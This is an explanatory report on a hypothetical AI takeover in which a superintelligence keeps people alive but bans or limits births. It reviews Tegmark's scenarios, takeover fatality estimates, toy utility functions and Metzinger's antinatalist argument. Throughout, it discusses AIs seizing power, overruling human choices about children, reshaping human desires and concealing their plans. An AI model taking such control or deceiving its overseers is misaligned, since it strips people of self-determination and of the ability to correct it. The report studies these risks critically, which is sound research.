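# If advanced AI let humans live but not have children: the "benevolent overlord" scenario

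## What the scenario says and how it differs from other AI outcomes

The "benevolent overlord" scenario is a hypothetical outcome of advanced artificial intelligence in which an AI system gains control of the world, keeps existing people alive, perhaps in great comfort, and stops or tightly limits new births. The label is informal, since researchers have no agreed name for this outcome. They have written little about it directly, so most of the relevant arguments come from work on how an AI might take power, whether creating people is wrong, what a ruler may do about reproduction, and whether benevolent rule is still a form of domination.

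The ruler in the scenario is a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans in nearly every domain. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger's *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)* describes one whose knowledge and general intelligence have irrevocably overtaken humanity's, leaving humans little hope of regaining control. An AI takeover happens when AI systems gain effectively all power against the intentions of those who built them. If people survive it, they are disempowered, meaning they no longer decide how the world runs.

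Humans can also lose power slowly, without anyone seizing it. *Populectomy.ai*, an essay on how AI might shrink the human population, quotes a summary of this process by Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote the paper *Gradual Disempowerment*. Kulveit argues that economies and states serve people largely because people are useful to them, so once human thinking stops being useful, those institutions will serve human interests less and less.

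None of this settles what happens to births. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes AIs with just enough regard for humanity to keep it going when that costs almost nothing, much as people would probably not let a civilisation of intelligent octopuses die out if saving it were cheap and safe. How likely such mercy is remains in dispute, but people who received it might well go on raising children as they pleased. The overlord scenario adds a particular policy to disempowerment, and three conditions pin it down:

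- **Survival.** The system keeps alive the people who are alive when it takes power.
- **Control.** The system determines whether new people come into the world and how many, and the people under it cannot overrule it.
- **Good intent.** The system acts, or claims to act, for the good of those people.

The words "or claims to act" matter because people living under the AI could not check whether the claim was true. A machine that cared for them and one that was only waiting for them to die off might treat them the same way for eighty years.

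### How births stop and how long people live

Two variables decide what such a world is like, and most of the later arguments turn on one or the other.

These outcomes differ partly in how births are reduced or ended. A birth ban is a rule or technical measure the system uses to stop all new human births, while a birth quota allows some. The system could also use inducement, leaving people free to have children but offering large rewards if they don't, or it could alter people's desires so that the wish for a child fades. Free choice is at the far end of the range, where people stop having children without anything pushing them to.

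The other variable is lifespan. The same birth policy would have very different outcomes depending on whether a superintelligence cures ageing. In the table, "last generation" means the people born just before births stop.

| How births stop | With ordinary lifespans | With indefinite lifespans |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Humanity ends when the last generation dies | The last generation lives on and nobody joins it |
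| Quota of one birth per death | Numbers hold steady and children stay common | Deaths become rare, so births do too |
| Inducement | Numbers fall as fast as people accept the offer | Numbers creep up through the people who refuse it |
| Altered desires | Ends as a ban does, with fewer complaints | Looks like a ban, with fewer complaints |
| Free choice | A slow decline that people could still reverse | A static population that could start growing again |

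A ban on having children would be a slow form of human extinction if people kept ordinary lifespans, though their lives might be very pleasant. If people could live indefinitely, humanity would survive at least until accidents killed the last generation. People who argue about the scenario without saying which lifespan they assume will often misunderstand each other.

### Cases at the edge

The scenario's definition includes a mild version in which the system permits exactly one birth for each death. People still become parents and schools stay open, but the system sets the number of births and nobody else can change it. If ageing were cured and people died only in accidents, this version would no longer be mild, because a couple could wait centuries for their turn to have a child.

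A population that stops wanting children is harder to classify. A useful test is whether people who changed their minds could have children. If they could, the system does not control births and the case falls outside the definition, however few children there are. If the system removed the wish with drugs, implants or very skilful persuasion, it prevents people from changing their minds, and the case falls inside the definition. The answer is less clear if an AI supplies entertainment so good that hardly anyone bothers to have a family. Whether that is inducement or free choice depends on why the AI supplies the entertainment, and the people enjoying it would have no way to find out.

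A system that forbids biological children but gives every household an artificial one as compensation still imposes a birth ban. Someone who regards the artificial child as a full person could reply that new people are still arriving and only the biological line has ended. That may weaken the objection that the future is empty, but it doesn't answer the objection of a couple who wanted to make the choice themselves.

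The benevolent overlord scenario requires good intent, which excludes some otherwise similar worlds. In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) retells Marshall Brain's novel *Manna* (2003), in which automation leaves most Americans unemployable. They live out their lives in drab, robot-run housing projects, fed, healthy and safe, while contraceptives in the water supply keep them from having children. The purpose is to phase them out and leave the rich with larger shares of what the robots produce. As in the benevolent overlord scenario, people survive and someone else controls their fertility, but not for their sake.

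A. Nobody, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks humans could realistically survive a superintelligent machine devoted to a single task only as its caretakers, serving as its last line of defence. If the machine also capped the number of caretakers, it would meet the conditions of survival and control. But it would be managing a workforce, and would count as a benevolent overlord only if it told the workers it was doing something else.

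The scenario also requires that existing people be allowed to live, so a small population alone does not qualify. *Populectomy.ai* argues that killing large numbers of people has always required many willing helpers who did not want to die themselves, and that this has made cooperation the better option. With AI in place of the helpers, a few humans could kill the rest. The remaining population might be the same size as under a strict quota, but the outcome would not fit the scenario because the others would have been killed.

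### Where it falls among Tegmark's twelve futures

Tegmark's book contains a well-known list of twelve scenarios that might follow the race to build human-level AI, ranging from utopia to self-destruction. Conn (2017), in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, summarizes each in a line or two for the Future of Life Institute, and none of the summaries mentions a limit on births. Tegmark's chapter does mention such limits several times, usually in passing.

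Nine of Tegmark's twelve scenarios are easy to set aside. Four contain no superintelligence: an egalitarian utopia without private property, a human surveillance state that bans the research, a return to pre-technological life, and self-destruction. In the "enslaved god" scenario, humans confine the machine and use it. The "conquerors" kill everybody. The "gatekeeper" blocks rival superintelligences and is indifferent to everything else people do, even dying out. In the "libertarian utopia", people and many superintelligences live alongside each other under a system of property rights. The "protector god" hides and intervenes only in ways that leave people feeling in charge of their own lives. Tegmark does not describe it interfering with fertility, although such interference would be hard to detect. The remaining three scenarios closely resemble the overlord scenario.

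The **benevolent dictator** is a single superintelligence that runs the world under strict rules to maximise human happiness, as the AI models it. Poverty and disease are gone. Everyone wears a bracelet, or an implant, that can watch, punish, sedate or kill the wearer. The AI has divided the Earth into sectors for different tastes, such as knowledge, art, pleasure, religion and wilderness, and people may move between them. Universal rules include bans on harming others, making weapons and building a rival superintelligence, and each sector adds its own. Most people approve of this and find their lives meaningful.

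Children still grow up in Tegmark's scenario, and the AI gives them all a basic education. But he also writes that some groups want as many children as they like and resent the AI dictator's population control, which it justifies on grounds of sustainability. In this report's terms, that policy is a quota. He says little else about it, and doesn't specify how large the limit is or how the AI enforces it. The complaint appears in a list of grievances that also includes those of gun enthusiasts and of scientists who want to build their own superintelligence.

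The quota is also slightly odd because Tegmark's dictator aims to work out what utopia looks like given the evolved preferences encoded in human genes, and a wish for children is presumably one of them. The glossary of *Life 3.0* defines a "friendly AI" as a superintelligence whose goals are aligned with ours, and Tegmark puts the dictator in that class. So in his scheme an AI can overrule people about the size of their families and still be friendly. The dictator's rise is not strictly speaking a takeover, since its makers hand over control willingly, but people born afterwards might not see much difference because they never agreed to it.

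In the **descendants** scenario, AIs replace humanity but give it a graceful exit. Every human gets an adorable robotic child who learns from them, adopts their values and makes them feel proud and loved. A global one-child policy gradually phases humans out. One child per couple roughly halves each generation, whereas a ban on having children would end births at once. The AIs treat the remaining humans so well that these humans think they are the most fortunate generation ever to have lived.

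Tegmark himself raises objections. The robots might lack consciousness, in which case they would not be anyone's descendants. A family with a robot baby and a human baby might come to resemble a present-day family with a baby and a puppy, with the human child in the puppy's place. The robots might also be pretending, and hiding their real plans until the last humans have died happy. This scenario is the closest to the version of the overlord scenario in which humans have ordinary lifespans. The main difference is that something the humans regard as their offspring survives them.

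The **zookeeper** AI keeps some humans around for roughly the reason people keep pandas. Tegmark supposes it would want at least a minimal breeding population, so births continue, but on a scale that suits the AI. He expects life there to be less fulfilling than it could be, because keepers design zoos for their own satisfaction, so this scenario fails the condition of good intent. He also sketches another route to the same outcome that comes closer to meeting that condition. Designers build a friendly AI to keep at least a billion humans safe and happy. It does so by confining people to a vast happiness factory stocked with virtual reality and recreational drugs, and it uses the rest of the Earth for other projects. Such an instruction sets a minimum population but gives the AI no reason to exceed it.

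The full overlord scenario matches none of the twelve. With a strict ban on having children, it would combine the government of the dictator scenario with the ending of the descendants scenario, though it need not include any descendants.

### Fading out by choice

Humanity could also dwindle without a ruler. Tegmark says the one-child policy in his descendants scenario may be unnecessary, because birthrates tend to fall among people who are comfortable, educated and busy. He points to Japan and Germany, and thinks the same decline could end humanity in a few millennia, though it might happen much faster if technology became entertaining enough. His example is the "Vites" of *Manna*, who live almost entirely in virtual reality, show no interest in physical children, and die when their bodies do.

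A scenario on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, calls this kind of ending a "gentle apocalypse". AI takes over the economy, meets everyone's basic needs, and then proves better than humans at friendship, art and sex. Each person settles into a private paradise and comes to find real people tiresome because they have needs of their own. People still feel they ought to have real babies, but only weakly, and most of humanity dies off contentedly, leaving the machines as its successors.

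Readers of the scenario were not convinced. One objected that many people want children and want the species to continue, and that robots willing to change nappies might encourage parenthood. The reader also asked whether the AIs in the story had people's interests at heart or were deliberately trying to get rid of them. If the AIs were trying to get rid of people, the gentle apocalypse is an overlord scenario in which they control births through inducement. It falls outside the definition if they had no such aim and anyone who wanted a family could still have one, because no one would be controlling births, although humans may still die out.

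Earlier fiction explored parts of this scenario. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel *Childhood's End* (1953), alien rulers called the Overlords end war and poverty, and people live well under them for decades. Then the children change into something no longer human and join a larger mind, leaving their parents as the last human generation. The Overlords oversee this process without banning births. In Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947), by contrast, robots built to serve people and guard them from harm forbid any activity that carries even a slight risk, and operate on the brains of those who remain unhappy. The story is not about births, but it shows well how sincere concern for people's welfare can become unbearable.

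### Terms for judging the outcome

People who agree on every fact about such a world can still disagree sharply about how bad it is, in large part because they disagree about how much people who do not yet exist matter.

Antinatalism is the view that bringing new people into existence is wrong or bad. In Metzinger's thought experiment, a well-meaning superintelligence arrives at this view. An antinatalist may consider the end of births the best thing about the scenario.

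On the total view, an outcome is better the more well-being it contains, including the well-being of people who would not otherwise exist. Tegmark reasons in a similar way when he argues that killing all humans would be more than a tenth worse than killing 90 per cent of them, because the victims would include all the descendants who might have lived, perhaps for billions of years on a vast number of planets. A birth ban kills nobody, but if it lasts, it also prevents most of those descendants from existing.

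According to the person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for someone, so creating a happy person is not in itself an improvement. The simple version counts only people who already exist. Under this version, the unborn lose nothing from a ban on having children, and the ban is bad only to the extent that it harms the living, including those who badly wanted a child.

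Tegmark says that, over the billions of years ahead, his "conquerors" and "descendants" scenarios differ only in how the last humans fare and what those humans believe will follow. That difference is almost negligible on the total view but nearly all that matters on the simple person-affecting view.

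## Why an AI might keep people alive but stop births

In the overlord scenario, an AI that holds all the power uses some of its resources to keep humans alive but stops them from having children. Many people who study AI takeover doubt that humans would survive one, so this section starts with the reasons an AI might keep them alive.

### What it would cost to keep people alive

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, discusses this question in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), which he describes as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. He thinks an AI with effectively all power and no motive to spare people would kill them, most likely as a by-product of industrial expansion. It might boil the oceans or take the biosphere apart for energy and material.

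Sparing people would take few of the AI's resources, however. Most of the loss would come from delay, since the AI would have to slow its expansion a little to keep people safe from it. Greenblatt thinks the delay would probably be under a month and very likely under a year. Because the universe is expanding, some distant galaxies would move out of reach in that time, but he expects the AI to lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually use. Preserving the Earth would take more than keeping people's bodies alive in shelters, though probably still less than a billionth. Keeping people only as uploads (digital emulations of their brains) might take about a trillionth.

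An AI that cared about people very slightly might therefore keep them alive. Greenblatt suggests that the AI might have some regard for humans itself, or that someone else, such as aliens it meets later, might give it something in return for keeping them. He also lists ways in which slight concern could fail. An impatient AI might treat a month's delay as a serious loss, and several AIs racing each other might be unable to accept any delay. Or the AI might never get round to it, as people and organisations rarely get round to tiny priorities unrelated to their other work, even when these would take few resources.

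Greenblatt's estimates are guesses, and they all assume that a takeover has happened. He gives an 85 per cent chance that the AI has at least slight concern for people and a 20 per cent chance that slight concern isn't enough, so the chance that it has enough concern to keep people alive is roughly 70 per cent. After some small adjustments, he puts the chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of people at 25 per cent, and the chance that it kills everyone at 15 per cent. The possibility that the AI actively wants people dead adds about 4 percentage points to the chance of extinction. The possibility of killing during the takeover, when a weaker AI might want to get rid of people who could fight back, adds about 5 more.

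That makes the chance of extinction roughly 25 per cent. In the other 75 per cent of cases, he expects about 35 per cent of people to die. This adds about another quarter of the population to expected deaths, for a total of around half of everyone alive.

### The case that nobody survives

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that an AI truly indifferent to people would destroy them rather than keep them alive. It could harvest energy from the biosphere as well as the sun. Even if it left people alone, they would freeze once it enclosed the sun or tore it apart. People could also endanger the AI by building another superintelligence, and Soares thinks it would be easier to take them apart than to watch them closely enough to prevent that.

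Soares accepts that an AI that enjoyed having people around would keep them, as people keep horses. The number of horses fell dramatically after the car arrived, and those that remain are there because some people like them. But he thinks that getting an AI to care about humans even a tiny bit is almost as hard as the whole problem of giving it the right goals. The horse comparison also applies to births, because an owner who is fond of every horse in a herd can still shrink it by breeding fewer, without killing any.

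Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied under Soares's post that the chance of billions of deaths was more like 50 per cent than 99 per cent. He guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everyone. He noted that a trillionth of humanity's own resources is about $100 a year, and that most societies would spend far more on treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He saw no good reason to be confident that a mind with messy preferences would not care at all about the civilisation that made it. He worried more about AIs fighting each other, when a few days' delay could lose a war, and about weak AIs that kill people in order to win.

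Soares answered that an AI might well care a little about something rather like humans. He expects it would then build an optimised facsimile of them, which he does not count as survival. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky take the same position in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that AI is overwhelmingly more likely to kill everyone.

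One reader of Greenblatt's notes also gave much lower odds than his, at most 10 to 15 per cent that the AI would care even a little. The reader attributed most of that to the prospect of dealing with aliens, and only about 1 per cent to concern the AI had picked up in training. The reader argued persuasively that a takeover would be evidence that training had failed, because an AI trained well enough to have real concern for humans probably wouldn't have taken over.

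*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* is more hopeful about survival. It treats survival without control as a likely result of the current course of AI development, partly because a mature superintelligence would have no use for people. Factory-farmed animals suffer because humans extract something valuable from them, but the AI would have nothing to extract from people. The essay suggests that training on human writing might be enough to produce the slight regard for humanity that its argument requires. A commenter calls this outcome very fragile, because people would die out if the AI cared slightly less about them and would get a real share of power if it cared slightly more.

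Christiano's argument about resources is more convincing, since nobody in the exchange shows that sparing people would take many of them. Soares's stronger point is about what the AI would care about, which could be the people now alive, the continuation of humanity, or something that merely resembles humans. A reply under *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes a stingy superintelligence that lets everybody die and restarts humanity later from genetic data and internet archives. An AI that banned births would instead spare the living and end humanity's future.

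### Whether a birth ban counts as extinction

Greenblatt counts an outcome as extinction if every human is dead within 300 years of the takeover and the takeover caused it. He excludes cases in which people could have carried on but made an informed decision to die out. He doesn't discuss birth bans, but his definition applies to them fairly clearly.

With ordinary lifespans, a ban on births would count as extinction. The longest human life on record lasted 122 years, so if births stopped on the day of the takeover, the last person would die long before the 300 years were up. With indefinite lifespans, many of the last generation could still be alive in year 300, and the ban would not count. The cut-off is a little arbitrary for lifespans in between. A ban would count if the AI extended human life to 250 years but not if it extended it to 350, although humanity would end either way.

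The exception for informed choice is harder to apply when the AI pays people not to have children. Someone who accepts the payment is deciding about her own life, not about the species, and if the AI hid its purpose, she wasn't informed either. Changing what people want could also count as death. By Greenblatt's definition, someone has died if the AI alters them without informed consent and leaves them an extremely different person, with wildly different preferences. Removing the wish for a child might not go that far for most people, but it could for some.

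Greenblatt's 25 per cent estimate leaves out birth bans, even though his definition would include some of them. He adds up ways in which an AI might kill everyone, and a ban needn't kill anyone. One commenter under Soares's post first gave a 50 per cent chance that a misaligned AI would kill more than 99 per cent of people after a takeover, and later lowered it to about 20 per cent. Both figures explicitly exclude cases in which the AI lets everyone live a normal lifespan and human civilisation then ends. Quoting any of these estimates as the chance that humanity ends therefore leaves out the possibility that it ends through a birth ban.

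### Caring only about people who already exist

An AI might stop births because its concern extends only to people who already exist. The sceptical reader of Greenblatt's notes sketched what such values might look like. Killing a living human costs the AI 1 unit of value, a star that it uses for its own purposes is worth 1,000, and a star that it gives to humans is worth 10. Written as a utility function, which is a formula for how much the AI values an outcome, this becomes:

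U = 1000A + 10H − K

Here A is the number of stars the AI uses for itself, H is the number it gives to humans, and K is the number of living humans it kills. The AI will accept small losses to avoid killing people, but it will never give humans a star, because it gets a hundred times more value from keeping the star than from giving it away. The formula doesn't include people who might be born later.

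With the reader's numbers, which are only an illustration, the AI would kill everyone if keeping them alive took a full billionth of its resources. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* gives a figure of about 4 billion reachable galaxies. If each has 100 billion stars, the AI could have 4 × 10²⁰ stars, worth 4 × 10²³ units. A billionth of that is 4 × 10¹⁴ units, while the AI would lose only 8 × 10⁹ units by killing all 8 billion people. To accept the delay, it would have to value each human life at 50,000 units, or fifty stars. "Slight" concern therefore has to mean that the AI will give up a tiny share of what it could have, even when that share is 400 billion stars.

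Suppose the AI does care enough. It would still slightly prefer that nobody be born, whether K covers everyone alive at any given time or only those alive at the takeover. In the first case, each baby is one more person the AI has to work around, so preventing the birth saves it trouble. In the second, a baby born later has no protection and the AI could kill the child for a trivial gain, so a ban on births would be the gentler policy.

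The formula also penalises killing people, but not letting them die. An AI that followed it would have no reason to cure ageing and could wait for the last generation to die out. To get indefinite lifespans, the formula would need another term for how long or how well people live. But many people badly want children, so a term for how well they live would have to count that wish too. The more fully the formula accounted for the wellbeing of living people, the worse a ban on births would score.

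This makes it hard to explain why the AI would choose a ban over a quota. A quota of one birth per death keeps the population at a size the AI has already shown it is willing to support. Greenblatt thinks the AI's main loss from keeping people alive is probably the initial delay, and a ban imposed afterwards would not recover it. The ban would save only the upkeep of a few billion people. The formula above does favour a ban, since it gives no weight to what people want, but it describes an AI that would give up billions of stars to avoid killing people and almost nothing to let them have families.

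Births might also stop without anyone deciding to ban them. By Greenblatt's figures, uploading people takes the fewest resources of any way to keep them alive, and uploaded people don't get pregnant. A new child among them would exist only if someone designed a new mind and provided the computing power to run it. An AI that cared only about existing people would have no reason to do this. That may be the most believable way for such an AI's concern to lead to no births, because a quota would take extra work.

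An AI's lack of interest in future humans wouldn't be enough to stop births among people who still have bodies. One commenter under another of Soares's posts, *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023), loathes factory farming and wishes chickens well, but wouldn't mind a future without them. Someone can feel that way and do nothing to stop chickens breeding. Similarly, a commenter under *But why would the AI kill us?* suggests that AIs trained on human culture might respect the boundaries of existing beings. Such an AI wouldn't create humans if there were none, but it would leave existing ones alone, and they would go on having children.

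Special concern for the living might not last either. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argues in a comment on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* that an AI that reflected on its values might stop favouring people who are already alive. He expects that any concern it had left would go to some idealised version of humans. Christiano doubts that people would lose nearly all their kindness to existing beings just by thinking longer, and it isn't obvious that an AI would. If Habryka is right, though, the AI would replace the living, and the overlord scenario would not occur. The scenario requires an AI that keeps caring about the living however long it reflects, but never comes to care whether they have children.

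### Growth, rivals and promises

An AI might limit births to prevent endless population growth. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), and the economist Robin Hanson, in *The Age of Em* (2016), describe a modern form of Thomas Malthus's problem, in which population grows until most people have only enough to live on. Both focus mainly on digital minds, which could copy themselves very quickly. Biological humans reproduce more slowly, but an AI that plans for millions of years would still take their growth into account. A population that grows by 1 per cent a year becomes about 20,000 times larger in a thousand years. Settling space doesn't solve the problem, because the volume that ships can reach at a fixed speed grows only with the cube of time, and steady percentage growth eventually overtakes that.

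An AI might stop births to limit population growth if it cares about how well people live in the far future, or at least about how much of its territory they take up. This is a good reason to limit births, but it doesn't require a total ban, because a quota could also stop growth completely. An AI that can detect and prevent every birth can also permit a fixed number.

A ban on births makes more sense if the AI's goal is for existing people to live as long as possible. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* points out that matter will run short in the very distant future, and that a small allotment would then limit how long individuals and civilisations could last. If humanity had a fixed store and nobody replaced those who died, the survivors' shares would last longer. But the benefit would come after the stars had burned out, and would go to people who had been childless the whole time.

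Fear of rivals explains a ban on births even less well. Soares's AI worries that humans will build another superintelligence, and fewer humans would mean fewer people to build one. But the dangerous people would be those who had just built the first one, and a ban leaves them alive and gives them a grievance. An AI that feared them would be more likely to kill them or destroy their computers. A commenter under Soares's post suggests that it could wreck human technology and leave 8 billion cavemen, who would pose no threat for a long time. Another commenter estimates that even several superintelligent police per person would use few resources compared with keeping the person alive. If so, the AI could police children too.

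An AI might instead keep a promise it had made only to people already alive. It could offer them safety and comfort if they didn't resist, and then honour the exact terms. This assumes an AI that values its word but feels no goodwill beyond it. Greenblatt suggests that sparing people might help an AI keep human allies for a time, which would give it some reason to make the offer. (He wouldn't call it a takeover if the AIs gained their power through such deals and largely kept them.) But the promise would explain only why people survived. The AI would need a further reason to stop them from having children, and people who had thought about the deal would probably have asked for it to cover children.

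Most of these motives therefore lead to a quota on births, or to no limit, unless the AI gives almost no weight to what living people want. The AI in A. Nobody's essay, which keeps humans as caretakers, would also want a steady supply of them. But an AI with antinatalist values would regard every birth as a harm, including one that replaces a death, so it would consider a quota less wrong than unlimited births but still wrong.

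### Writing population ethics into an AI

Population ethics is the branch of philosophy that deals with rules about how many people there should be. A designer could try to avoid the problems above by giving the AI a better rule of this kind, but each of the obvious candidates has a serious problem. The table shows how an AI's score changes when it allows the birth of one person with lifetime well-being w, in a world of N people with average well-being a. It ignores any effect on the people already there.

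| What the AI maximises | Change when the person is born | What the AI is inclined to do |
|---|---|---|
| Total well-being | w | Add people as long as their lives are worth living |
| Average well-being | (w − a) / (N + 1) | Prevent births likely to fall below the average |
| Well-being of existing people | 0 | Ignore the new person |

An AI that maximised total wellbeing might fill the world with enormous numbers of people whose lives were barely worth living, which the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. It might also prefer digital minds to humans because they would take up less room. An AI that maximised average wellbeing could ban births in a very happy world if it expected the next generation to be slightly less happy. An AI that counted only the wellbeing of existing people would be indifferent to whether new people were born, so small considerations such as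 cost or convenience could decide whether it allowed births.

The problem extends beyond these three rules. Philosophers have proved several theorems showing that no ranking of possible populations can satisfy a short list of conditions that most people find hard to reject. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019), Peter Eckersley drew on such theorems to argue that a powerful AI should not pursue one utility function with certainty, because pursuing any such function would sometimes require actions that seem plainly wrong to people. He proposed that its objectives include uncertainty about which outcome is better.

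That kind of uncertainty would favour a quota over a ban. If the AI later concluded that new people mattered a great deal, it could raise the quota, but after a long ban there might be nobody young enough to have children without special technology.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell offers another approach in *Human Compatible* (2019). He proposes machines that aim only to satisfy human preferences but are unsure what those preferences are and must learn them from people. Such a machine could consider only living people's preferences and still have a strong reason to permit births, since living people have strong views about children. It wouldn't need to settle whether creating a happy person is good in itself. But a sufficiently capable machine could change what people want, and if nobody wanted children, a world without births would satisfy everyone in it.

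### How likely this outcome is

Nobody appears to have published a probability for a birth ban under an AI that keeps people alive. In his exchange with Christiano, Soares mentions a small, limited and eventually childless future for humans, but only as an example of something he doesn't expect. Existing estimates give at most a rough upper limit, because an AI has to spare people before it can stop them having children. Greenblatt puts the chance that it cares enough to spare them at roughly 70 per cent, while the reader who disagreed with him puts it at no more than 15 per cent. Neither estimates how likely such an AI would then be to stop births.

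## The argument that a benevolent AI would end human births

An AI that considered every birth a harm would have a reason to prefer a ban to a quota, which most of the other motives don't supply. Metzinger describes how a well-meaning machine might reach that view. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. The superintelligence understands ethics better than people do, and people accept this. It respects their interests and the values they gave it, including the happiness of all sentient beings.
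2. It discovers that conscious creatures suffer far more often than they notice. Their lives almost never reach even a neutral balance.
3. It discovers that people implicitly value the relief of suffering above the increase of happiness, though they don't fully realise this.
4. Nobody can suffer from not existing.
5. Non-existence is therefore in the best interest of all future self-conscious beings on Earth.
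6. People can't see this because of "existence bias", an evolved drive to prolong their own existence at almost any cost.

The superintelligence then "decides to act benevolently". Metzinger doesn't say what it does, but the obvious reading is that it sets out to end births.

He insists this is not a prediction, and he gives it no probability. He wants to show that a machine could become antinatalist for purely ethical reasons, without a programming error or any hostility to people. The antinatalists he has in mind think humanity should end peacefully, by having no more children. Metzinger's German newspaper version, *Die mitfühlende Superintelligenz, die Böses schafft* ("The compassionate superintelligence that creates evil", 2017), also offers the scenario as a possible reason why we see no sign of other advanced civilisations.

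### Whether people suffer more than they notice

Taken at face value, surveys don't support the second premise. In *Most People Are Happy* (1996), the psychologists Ed Diener and Carol Diener found that average well-being was above neutral in 86 per cent of the 43 countries whose surveys they examined. The *World Happiness Report* uses a scale from 0, the worst possible life, to 10, the best. In its 2025 edition, national averages ran from about 1.4 in Afghanistan to 7.7 in Finland, and most were above 5.

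Those are people's judgements of their lives as a whole, which might differ from how their days feel. Daniel Kahneman and Alan Krueger proposed measuring the share of time in which a person's strongest feeling is negative. In American surveys, this was around a fifth of waking time.

Metzinger would distrust all these figures because the people answering have the bias he describes. He thinks an assessment without that bias would give suffering much more weight than ordinary surveys and psychological studies do. The philosopher David Benatar, whose *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) is the best-known defence of antinatalism, adds that people remember good experiences more readily than bad ones and get used to poor conditions. Separately, nobody has established which rung of the ladder marks a life worth living.

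But existence bias, as Metzinger defines it, is a bias toward staying alive. A woman can be terrified of dying and still report correctly that she enjoyed her lunch. To dismiss her report, he needs another bias, one that distorts how people judge ordinary moments, and evolution could have made those moments seem either better or worse than they are. Animals that overreact to threats tend to survive, so people may well dwell on pain and danger more than is warranted.

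Metzinger admits that the premise might be false, and he leaves open how the AI would measure suffering. He proposes a smallest unit of suffering, the "negative self-model moment", in which a conscious system has an unpleasant experience and identifies with it. Counting these moments wouldn't be enough, because an itch would count the same as a kidney stone. The AI would also need to measure their intensity and compare it with the intensity of pleasure.

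### How much extra weight suffering gets

Metzinger supports his third premise with a common intuition, that helping someone who is suffering is more urgent than making a happy person happier. Most people would agree. But the intuition concerns people who already exist, and it doesn't say how much more urgent. Suppose the AI scores a life like this:

V = P − kS

P is the pleasure in the life, S is the suffering, and k is how heavily the AI weighs suffering relative to pleasure. If a fifth of the moments in a life are bad and the rest are good, all equally intense, then P is four times S. The AI would score that life below zero only if k were above 4. If half the moments were bad, any k above 1 would give a score below zero.

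The empirical premise and the weighting therefore have to be judged together, and Metzinger settles neither. He asks whether his superintelligence would give relative or absolute priority to avoiding suffering. With absolute priority, no amount of pleasure could make up for one toothache. It's hard to believe that people have held this value all along without knowing it.

In *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment*, Lukas Gloor sees many reasons to think that reducing suffering matters more than creating happiness, and he finds substantial merit in existence bias. But he objects that a calculation based only on pleasant and unpleasant experience leaves out people's goals and what gives their lives meaning. Someone who trains for years to climb a mountain may be miserable for much of the way up and still be right to value the climb.

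### Whether never existing can be better

Nobody suffers from not existing, but nobody enjoys it either. A being that never exists has no interests, so it is odd to conclude that non-existence is in its best interest. Metzinger needs something more to get from his fourth premise to his fifth, and Benatar's argument could provide it. Benatar compares two cases:

| | The person exists | The person never exists |
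|---|---|---|
| **Pain** | Present, which is bad | Absent, which is good |
| **Pleasure** | Present, which is good | Absent, which is not bad |

He holds that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. Never existing is therefore better than existing with respect to pain, and no worse with respect to pleasure. In the formula above, P drops out of the comparison and only −kS is left, so a life containing any pain would be worse than never existing, however wonderful the rest of it was.

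Benatar defends the table by pointing to judgements it would explain. Most people think it is wrong to create a child who will suffer terribly, but don't think anyone has a duty to create a happy one. We are sad to hear of people suffering on a distant island, but we don't grieve for the happy people who might have lived on an uninhabited one.

The right-hand column seems to use two standards. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman argued in a 2009 review that Benatar switches between what is good for a person and what is good in itself. Neither absence is good or bad for a person who never exists, because there is no such person. If the standard is instead how good the world is, the missing pain makes the world better and the missing pleasure makes it worse. The asymmetry disappears if he sticks to either standard.

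Benatar can reply that he is judging by the interests of the person who would have existed, but that person would also have had an interest in pleasure. A simpler explanation of the judgements he appeals to is that the duty not to harm people is stronger than the duty to benefit them. Harman's objection seems to succeed, and without the asymmetry, Metzinger's argument depends on how much suffering lives contain.

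### Having children without their consent

Seana Shiffrin's argument doesn't require most lives to be bad. In *Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm* (1999), she imagines a rich man who can share his fortune with the people of a nearby island only by dropping gold from a plane. He takes care not to hit anyone, but one piece breaks a man's arm. The injured man is glad on the whole to have the gold. Shiffrin thinks the donor still wronged him by injuring him without his consent merely to make him better off.

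A rescuer who breaks an unconscious man's arm while saving his life, by contrast, harms him to prevent something worse. Shiffrin argues that having a child is more like dropping the gold, because nothing bad happens to the child if the parents don't conceive, whereas a child who is born will face pain and death and can't escape them without great harm. She concludes that having children is less innocent than people suppose and that parents may owe their children something for it, but not that it is wrong overall.

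One objection is that consent matters because people have a will that others can override, and before conception, unlike in the case of the man under the plane, there is nobody with a will. Shiffrin could answer that the child will bear the burdens once it exists. That reply makes the consent argument stronger than it first appears, but it doesn't show that the burdens outweigh everything else.

Her argument also gets weaker as life improves. If a superintelligence cured disease and made death optional, the burdens that parents impose would be much lighter. Benatar's argument would hardly change, because by his reasoning a single pinprick of pain makes a life not worth starting.

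### Who decides what "ethics" means

Metzinger says people accept the AI as a moral authority, but he denies that there are moral facts for it to discover. In his view, the superintelligence looks for the best way to make people's conflicting moral intuitions consistent. Gloor objects mainly to this step. He strongly suspects that there is no uniquely correct way to teach an AI ethics, so the result depends on choices its designers made at the start.

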